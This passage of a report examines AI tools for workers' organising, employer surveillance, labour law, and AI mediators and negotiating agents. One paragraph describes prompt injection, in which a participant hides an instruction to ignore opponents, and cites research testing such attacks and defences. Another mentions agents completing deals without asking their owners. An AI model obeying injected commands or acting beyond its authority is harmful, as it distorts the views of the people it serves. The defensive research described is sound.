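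Workers sent the chatbot screenshots of their pay, and it compared each payment with the old formula. For a $100 order, the formula gave $12.50, so a payment of $11 would be a cut of $1.50. The analysis covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers. On average, workers earned 8% more per order under the new system, but about 41% of them earned less, and half of those lost at least 10%.

The software sometimes dropped a digit, turning a $16 payment into $6, which would have looked like a huge pay cut, so Calacci and Pentland excluded orders whose figures did not add up. *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* reported that by early October the share of workers who had earned less in the latest week had reached 60%. Some Shipt workers went on strike on 15 October. The audit gave them evidence for their complaint, though that does not mean it restored their pay. When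 Calacci and Pentland published their paper two years later, no workers' group had adopted the tool without help from researchers.

British drivers have an advantage over Shipt's workers, because data protection law lets them ask a company for a copy of their records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used such requests to study 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group that represents gig workers, collected the data, and drivers helped to choose the questions. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In the year after it introduced variable pricing in 2023, its median share rose, with Uber taking as much as 50% on some trips, and most of the drivers earned less per hour. The drivers were volunteers and may not be typical. The study compares pay before and after the pricing change, so it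 cannot show whether having the data helped drivers to win anything.

There is a stronger case that FairFare, a tool that estimates what share of each fare a ride-hailing company keeps, changed an outcome. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe in *FairFare* how they built it with a Colorado drivers' union whose transparency bill had failed in 2023. Some organisers blamed the defeat partly on company lobbyists, who could cite internal data when the union had only anecdotes and screenshots. FairFare collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to show drivers what each passenger paid and what the driver received.

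Two of the union's organisers said in an interview that the data helped them negotiate the bill and influenced its wording. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any particular phrase to the data, and the organisers also had an extra year to prepare. The law set no minimum pay and no limit on the companies' share.

Some of the data did not suit the campaign because it showed that drivers had overestimated the companies' average share of fares. Organisers preferred to cite extreme cases in which a company kept 80% or more of the fare. Those cases were real, but a legislator who heard only about them would have had a misleading idea of a typical trip. Organisers, like their opponents, can use accurate data to make one-sided propaganda.

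### How strong the evidence is

The Workers Lab makes the largest claim for a tool of this kind, saying that its Aged Care Watch platform in Australia helped to win a $7.5 billion pay rise for care workers. The platform collected 11,162 reports about understaffing in care homes from workers, residents and families, and mapped them. The organisation presents it as a way to display data rather than as AI, and does not explain how much it contributed to the pay rise.

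| Tool | Evidence of use | Evidence that it saved time | Evidence that it changed an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility Workers' grievance records | Local 1-2 has converted years of files | Expected, but no figures | None reported |
| SEIU Local 503 chatbot | Over 77% of more than 400 worker leaders | Builder's claim, without figures | None reported |
| UNITE HERE contract search | No figures | None reported | None reported |
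| WorkIt | Walmart workers and some unions | A union hoped it would | Founder's claim that it aided a successful campaign |
| Shipt Calculator | 140 workers | None reported | It revealed pay cuts, but its effect on pay is unknown |
| FairFare | 45 drivers in Colorado | Organisers say it replaced screenshots | Organisers say it influenced a state law |
| Aged Care Watch | 11,162 reports | None reported | Builder's claim that it helped to win a pay rise |

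The time savings are plausible even without figures. Law360's *Labor Attorneys Find Value And Risk In Using AI Tools* reports that labour lawyers who use AI find it speeds up tedious work, although others use it little or not at all. But nobody quoted in these accounts credits AI with winning union recognition or a grievance. None of the accounts compares workplaces that had a tool with similar ones that did not, so they cannot separate the tool's effect from that of determined organisers who would have used whatever tools they had.

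Unions have gained more from negotiating over AI in the workplace than from using AI tools themselves. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* reports that the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Politico journalists took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI reporting tools, which management then dismantled. Workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, won the right to negotiate before management introduces new AI. The Partnership on AI describes agreements in Ireland, Italy and Pennsylvania that protect about 30,000 union members. However, Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) cites an arbitration ruling as a sign of employer resistance. Unions won these enforceable contract terms through ordinary bargaining power, so the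 terms are not evidence that AI tools make unions stronger.

### What employers can do with AI

Employers can use AI to prepare for negotiations much as unions do. *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises employers, recommends software that compares a company's union contracts with each other and with public ones, and drafts clauses that favour management.

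It also describes software that scans company messaging systems for complaints and shows where morale is low. Morgan Lewis considers this technically feasible but warns that it could amount to illegal surveillance and discourage workers from exercising their rights. The firm earns money by advising companies on such risks, so it has some reason to emphasise both what the technology can do and how badly it could go wrong.

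Such software could help an employer even if it were too inaccurate to identify individual organisers. Suppose a company has two warehouses with 1,000 workers each. Nobody is organising at the first, but 50 people are at the second. The software flags 80% of organisers and 5% of everyone else, so it flags 50 people at the first warehouse and about 88 at the second. More than half of those 88 are not organisers, but the company can still use the higher count to decide where to send its anti-union consultants. A union could not rely on such a rough guess, because it needs individual workers to sign cards and then vote.

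Sara Steffens, a former officer of the Communications Workers of America, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that companies routinely search emails for signs of union activity, and that key cards and GPS can show them when workers gather (*Testimony of Sara Steffens*). She said that during the union campaign at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, the company monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private. Amazon may therefore have been able to see some organisers' plans.

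Steffens wants stronger labour laws, so her evidence also deserves some scrutiny. Her figure that nearly three-quarters of American employers track workers comes from a survey by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software. She says Amazon is now expanding its surveillance with a system that maps threats to the business, including union activity, but she cites a news report from 2020. These problems don't disprove her case, but the 2020 report is weak evidence about what employers do with current AI.

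Consultants and lawyers who work for employers have the opposite incentive, because they win business when companies fear unions. LRI Online's *How Labor Unions Are Leveraging AI to Level Up Organizing* (2025) claims, without providing evidence, that unions use AI to predict strikes, analyse workers' Slack messages and find people who are ready to organise. Colletta (2026), in *AI is fueling union interest, but only 9% of orgs are ready*, reports research by Littler, a law firm that represents employers. Littler sells help with preparation, so the finding that 91% of organisations are unprepared is useful to it.

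Activists who oppose a government face a greater danger, because the government often controls the police and the courts as well as the surveillance. It may not care much whether its software identifies organisers accurately. If police question 88 people and only 40 are organisers, the other 48 still learn that joining a movement is dangerous. A government can also cut off a movement's evidence, as Russia's reportedly did when it stopped releasing the polling-station footage that activists had searched with AI.

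### Legal limits in the United States and Britain

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act prohibits employers from spying on workers to detect or suppress organising, but Steffens says an employer that does so may only have to post a notice admitting it. No federal law requires companies to tell staff that they are monitoring them, although state laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware do. Morgan Lewis warns employers against using AI focus groups to bypass a union, because this may count as illegal direct dealing with its members.

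Enforcement has weakened under the second Trump administration. Whitbread's *Labor Organizing and AI*, an article for Littler, reports that in 2025 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, withdrew a memorandum on electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. The withdrawal left the ban on spying in place but made action against new kinds of surveillance less likely. President Trump had also fired a board member, which left the board with too few members to issue decisions. According to Steffens, the board now has a backlog of more than 15,000 cases, and the median wait for a worker's complaint to become a formal charge is over 400 days. An employer could defeat a campaign long before then by illegally identifying and firing its leaders.

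Britain is introducing more specific protection against blacklisting, the practice of listing union supporters so that employers can avoid hiring them. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows the government to extend the existing rules. Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections* explains that the new rules will cover lists created by predictive technology, lists compiled by third parties, and lists that an employer uses to discriminate, even if they were not created for that purpose. This should make it harder for a company to blame its software or a supplier for a blacklist.

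However, the government does not expect these rules to take effect until 2027, and the law firm Osborne Clarke lists their details as awaiting consultation. The Act also gives unions a right to seek access to workplaces, which was due to begin on 30 October 2026. Organisers may find this right more useful than any chatbot because it helps them meet workers in person.

European Union rules for gig platforms go further. The law firm Fisher Phillips says they prohibit platforms from processing workers' private conversations or data that predict union activity. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, but in August Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress as slow.

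### The risk to members' data

Union software creates new records that an employer or government might obtain. Union Copilot's *SMS Terms & Consent* (2026), for example, describes a service that lets members text their concerns to a steward. A private company runs the service and logs the messages. If a worker wrote that her supervisor had threatened her, her message could help the union prove the threat. But a hacker could steal the message, or an employer in a lawsuit could try to subpoena it from the union or the company. In parts of the United States, the law protects conversations with a steward less firmly than conversations with a lawyer.

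The sorting that makes a grievance database useful also makes a breach more dangerous. An intruder would need weeks to read a cabinet full of old files, but could list the most active members in seconds once AI has sorted the files by name, worksite and complaint. Deleting old records would reduce the danger, but Dillon wants the databases to preserve what the union has learned when its leaders change. Once a case is closed, a branch could remove the names and keep the settlement terms, which help in later cases.

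Organisations can also limit who handles the data. For the Uber audit, Worker Info Exchange processed drivers' files on an office laptop that only one senior staff member could use, and removed or disguised personal details before sharing the files with researchers. The UNITE HERE search tool runs on a local model for similar reasons. Casillas advises negotiators to check whether an AI service is open or closed and how long it keeps their conversations. This matters a great deal if a union tells a chatbot the lowest pay offer it would accept.

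Even honest warnings about privacy can help an employer. Fortune (2016) reported that Walmart had told managers to describe WorkIt as a scheme to collect workers' personal information. According to Retail Dive, Walmart denied discouraging anyone from downloading it. The app did ask users for their name, email address, telephone number and postcode at registration, though by 2018 people could use it anonymously. Anonymity protected workers from exposure but also let company spies join. Other groups could keep spies out by requiring membership numbers, but then they had to know who each user was.

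### Which side gains more

AI seems most likely to help unions that already have a contract and regular negotiations. A large employer can afford lawyers to compare hundreds of agreements, while a small union branch may have only a few volunteers, so cheap software could narrow the gap. Casillas describes an experiment with 120 senior business executives that suggests how much a side without AI could lose. Buyers got deals 48.2% better when only they had an LLM, and sellers got outcomes 40.6% better when only they had one. When both had one, their combined gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did.

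These figures come second-hand from a slide, and the executives were negotiating simulated business deals. Unlike them, a union must answer to its members and may have to threaten a strike. Larger combined gains also do not guarantee workers a larger share. Still, the results suggest that being the only side without AI would hurt a union more than both sides having it would hurt an employer.

Employers have the advantage before a union exists because they own the email system, cameras and key cards, and can use them to watch workers without their consent. An organiser's app reaches only workers who choose to install it, and the most frightened may be the last to do so. Axios reports that unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025, so far more workers face this disadvantage than can benefit from a contract chatbot. AI will probably help established unions serve their members better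 but make new unions harder to form, unless the law restricts surveillance and regulators enforce it.

Gig workers have partly reversed this imbalance by studying the companies that monitor them, but they have depended on researchers and access to data. Worker Info Exchange could request Uber's records under British law, though Calacci and colleagues say platforms often failed to comply. Since February 2025, Colorado law has required companies to show drivers, on a single screen, what the passenger paid and what the driver earned, so drivers there can work out the company's share of a fare without FairFare.

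## Can AI mediators turn discussion into binding agreement?

AI mediators have helped small groups write statements that most members endorse, and AI agents have negotiated deals over second-hand goods that people then exchanged. A union contract is harder to reach because someone on each side must have the authority to sign it, the two sides must agree on a sum of money, members usually have to vote for it, and breaking it must carry a penalty.

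### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind named their AI mediator after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with a group of about five people on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

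1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading drafts.
5. Members rank these drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
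6. The system drafts new statements in response, and members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The method of combining rankings favours compromises. Suppose one draft lowers the voting age for all elections, another lowers it only for local elections, and a third keeps it at 18. Two of the five members want the full change, two want no change, and all four rank the local option second. The fifth ranks the local option first. If only first choices counted, the local option would come last with one vote. But it wins under this method because it beats each other draft head-to-head by three votes to two.

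Rankings record the order of people's preferences but not their strength, so members cannot gain influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a draft. But someone who would lose their home under a proposal also counts no more than someone who finds it mildly annoying.

### What changed in the groups

The experiments involved 5,734 British adults, most recruited through an online research platform. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received some training, and they earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time.

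The AI had a modest advantage over amateurs, who also had no round of criticism to help them improve their statements. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but the researchers still found stronger endorsement for them after adjusting for length. The AI wrote each statement in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

The discussions also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group that agreed and disagreed with a position, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. The gap grew by about eight points on average, equivalent to one member joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

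The statements seem to have made a difference, because groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups also appeared to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

The first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the text. After the round of criticism, that weight rose to 0.36.

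Tessler and colleagues then repeated the process with 200 people representative of the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and for making it easier to seek asylum from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no experts, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that began with a false belief about prisons could have based its agreement on that belief. The participants also had no power over prison policy and gave up nothing by agreeing.

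### Polis and ride-hailing in Taiwan

Polis, an online platform, can include far more people because it does not ask them to agree on a text. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software then groups people who vote alike, much as Community Notes infers its raters' viewpoints, and looks for statements with support in every group.

Suppose 1,000 people discuss ride-hailing apps, and Polis sorts them into a group of 800 and a group of 200. In the larger group, 95% agree that anyone with a car should be free to carry passengers, but only 20% of the smaller group do. In both groups, 75% agree that every driver must have passenger insurance. The first statement has more support overall, at 80% compared with 75%. But Polis multiplies the groups' levels of support, so the first statement scores 0.19 (0.95 × 0.20) and the second scores 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75).

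Taiwan used Polis to discuss the regulation of ride-hailing apps as part of vTaiwan, a public consultation process. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process contributed to later legislation. This is a more substantial result than a high rating in an experiment, but the participants were advising the government, and officials and legislators decided which points to adopt. A fair test of vTaiwan would also count the topics on which participants agreed but the government did nothing.

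Lack of authority is an even larger obstacle in armed conflicts. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 project that used AI and large online dialogues to find common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But peacebuilders cannot commit a government or an armed group to a statement they agree on.

### Reasoned agreement or agreeable wording?

People may endorse a statement because they have thought through their differences, or because the model's wording offends nobody. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the Habermas Machine's ratings cannot be used to tell which has happened. He recommends a measure from research on citizens' assemblies, the Deliberative Reason Index, which compares how similar two people's reasons are with how similar their policy preferences are. Two people who give the same reasons but want opposite policies lower the group's score.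 A divided group can still score well if its members' policy preferences differ about as much as their reasons do.

Flechtner's own evidence comes from 1,980 simulations, most of which had five AI agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly. The agents argued about as well and as respectfully as people. But compared with human groups, they began with a third of the diversity, and their scores on the index improved at most about 30% as much. These results are a good reason not to replace citizens with simulated ones, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that drafts statements for real people to criticise.

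The Habermas Machine's developers share part of this concern. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) accepts that in very large groups, a system built to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages that everyone can inspect. The 2024 experiments used groups of no more than five.

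Dong and colleagues looked for signs that vague statements win wider support. They define a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit in particular cases. For each case, the score is

4 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the average judgement that the statement permits it, from 0 to 1. Suppose a group agrees that "prisons should hold fewer people where this is safe", and 30 people consider whether that would allow the early release of a certain burglar. If they split evenly, the score is 1. If 27 say yes and three say no, it is 0.36.

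In four Polis discussions from Taiwan and Austria, more ambiguous statements did not win significantly more support across groups. In the Habermas Machine's data, such statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic, while opposition barely changed.

This is somewhat reassuring, but AI models stood in for the people judging each case. When Dong and colleagues compared the models' scores with those of real people on 20 university speech policies, the correlation was only 0.48. The scores are also relative, so they can show that vaguer statements did no better than clearer ones on the same topic, but not that the clearer ones were precise enough to enforce.

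### When AI agents bargain with each other

AI agents can agree on exact terms when the deal is simple. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an AI agent then bargained for each of them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

The company also ran versions of the market in which it gave some people a weaker model without telling them. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more as a seller than the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was roughly 12–13% of the average price, which was about $20. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

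People with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals at 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger model, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. If a union's agent were weaker than the employer's, its members might be just as satisfied with a worse contract. They would need to compare it with contracts at similar workplaces to find out that it was worse.

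Other experiments suggest that the choice of model matters. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Qwen model got better deals as both buyers and sellers, and the seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which paired leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, argues that a model's bargaining strength depends on its opponent.

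Knowing what the other side values may help AI negotiators less than expected. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what their opponents valued. The agents understood this early on but did not reliably use it to get better deals, and opening offers heavily influenced the final terms. In Anthropic's market, telling agents to be tough made no significant difference. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was crucial to success in a large competition between AI negotiators, although dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they did reach.

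The agents in Anthropic's market could complete deals without asking their owners, and one bought an employee the same snowboard he already owned. That mistake was minor, but a bad three-year wage agreement would seriously affect a union's members, which is one reason they vote before a contract takes effect.

### Pay and AI in the Kaiser Permanente talks

Suppose an AI mediator gets a union and an employer to endorse a statement that pay should keep up with the cost of living while the company remains competitive. The statement does not settle how large the pay rise should be or who should give way. Tessler and colleagues say in their 2026 article that they see such statements as material for further discussion, negotiation or a vote, and do not intend them to be binding policy.

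A recent human-led negotiation shows how far apart these stages can be. Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American healthcare company, has more than 240,000 employees, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them. In 2025 the two sides sent questions about AI in the workplace to a separate group of 17 union and 17 management representatives. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, observed its meetings, which totalled more than 150 hours. Facilitators asked each side to explain the interests behind its demands, an approach called interest-based bargaining.

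AI played a small part in the talks. Some members used ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to summarise and sort the two sides' interests and to suggest principles, then debated and refined the results. This is close to what the Habermas Machine does, but the members could argue with each other and had to answer to colleagues.

Their hardest disagreement was about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when managers first define a problem that AI might solve. Managers raised concerns about confidentiality and delay. One also warned that "inception" was hard to define and could lead to many grievances if it appeared in the contract.

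The final text created a task force with five members from each side and gave existing teams of frontline staff and managers a role in suggesting uses for AI. A preamble promised employees a voice at every stage, but Kochan and colleagues note that it set no clear, enforceable limits. Vague wording may have helped win support here, because precise words would have given workers grounds for a formal complaint, though it did not win more support in the discussions Dong and colleagues studied.

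The main bargaining committee approved the AI text in August 2025, but pay talks went badly. The unions wanted to recover what members had lost to inflation, while Kaiser pointed to difficult years ahead. Alliance unions struck for five days in October, and one of them, which represents nurses and other clinicians, struck for another four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser then ended the national negotiations and dealt with each local union separately.

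By March the local unions had accepted a rise of 21.5% over four years, the figure Kaiser had offered in October. Members ratified the agreements, and the two sides added the AI text to each local contract. Turning the agreed text into a contract took seven months, two strikes and a settlement on pay.

An AI mediator might have shortened the 150 hours of discussion. It could also have stated both sides' views on pay fairly, but neither side would have learned from that how long the other could withstand a strike. Kaiser was an unusually favourable setting. It had had a labour-management partnership since 1997, and its existing protection against layoffs took the most divisive issue off the AI group's agenda. Kochan had advised both sides before he began observing, and the researchers did not attend management's private meetings, so their account may be more positive about the process than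 an outsider's.

Enforcing the rulings of Forethought's proposed AI arbitrators presents a similar difficulty. Forethought acknowledges that the rulings would matter only if courts recognised them or the contract could enforce itself, for example by releasing money held in escrow.

### Fake participants and hidden instructions

Anyone who can join an open consultation can flood it with fake accounts. Suppose two real groups on Polis support a compromise by 80% and 70%, which gives it a score of 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7). An operator adds 200 accounts that vote alike and reject whatever the real groups accept. If the software treats these accounts as a third group with 5% support for the compromise, the score falls to 0.028 (0.56 × 0.05). The operator could block every compromise this way without a majority.

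Organisers can prevent this by deciding who takes part. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, selected participants for the representative assembly in the Habermas Machine study at random within demographic groups. A union can check names against its membership list. Both methods make a consultation less open, but they stop a swarm from simply volunteering.

Real participants can still manipulate an AI mediator. Because criticism gave minorities more weight in the revised statements, a participant might exaggerate an objection to pull the text towards their side. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to influence it through repeated use.

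A participant can also hide a command to the model in an opinion, a tactic called prompt injection. For example, someone might end a paragraph on the minimum wage with an instruction to ignore everyone who opposes raising it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests such attacks on data from a British deliberation experiment and describes how they can amplify some views, suppress others or redirect the consensus. It also tests a defence that combines software to detect hidden commands, a structured summary of each opinion and further training of the model.

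The Habermas Machine's design also offers some protection. A draft that followed the hidden command would still have to do well in the other members' predicted rankings, and those members could then reject or criticise it. But if the command affected every draft, members could choose only among distorted statements. Publishing the opinions alongside the result would let members look for tampering, although it would make some people less frank.

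### Equal votes and unequal power

Critics also worry that mediation can make a conflict of interests look like a misunderstanding. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several versions of this argument. Volpe thinks a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to communicate on their own terms. Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that such technological fixes take politics out of political disputes and bypass the organisations that represent people.

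If a landlord and four tenants used the Habermas Machine in a dispute over rent, each would have one vote on the wording, and they might all endorse a statement about keeping the building affordable and well maintained. The landlord would still set the rent and could still evict someone. He could also use the statement as evidence that the tenants were content.

The developers' best reply is that ordinary discussion is unequal too, because confident speakers dominate meetings and people hide unpopular views. Collecting opinions privately and weighting everyone's rankings equally reduces both problems, and the Habermas Machine gave dissenters slightly more than their share of influence. The system can also produce a statement of what a group disagrees about, which would be more useful to the tenants than the appearance of agreement.

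This reply covers inequality within the discussion, but someone also has to choose the question and decide who takes part. If the landlord asks how to phase in a rent increase, even a fair process will leave out whether the rent should rise at all. People who distrust AI may also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology.

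The tenants could instead use the system among themselves to agree on their demands before they meet the landlord, but they would still need a way to make him accept them. Kochan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Kaiser, where they think workers' influence depended on leverage as well as formal opportunities to be heard.
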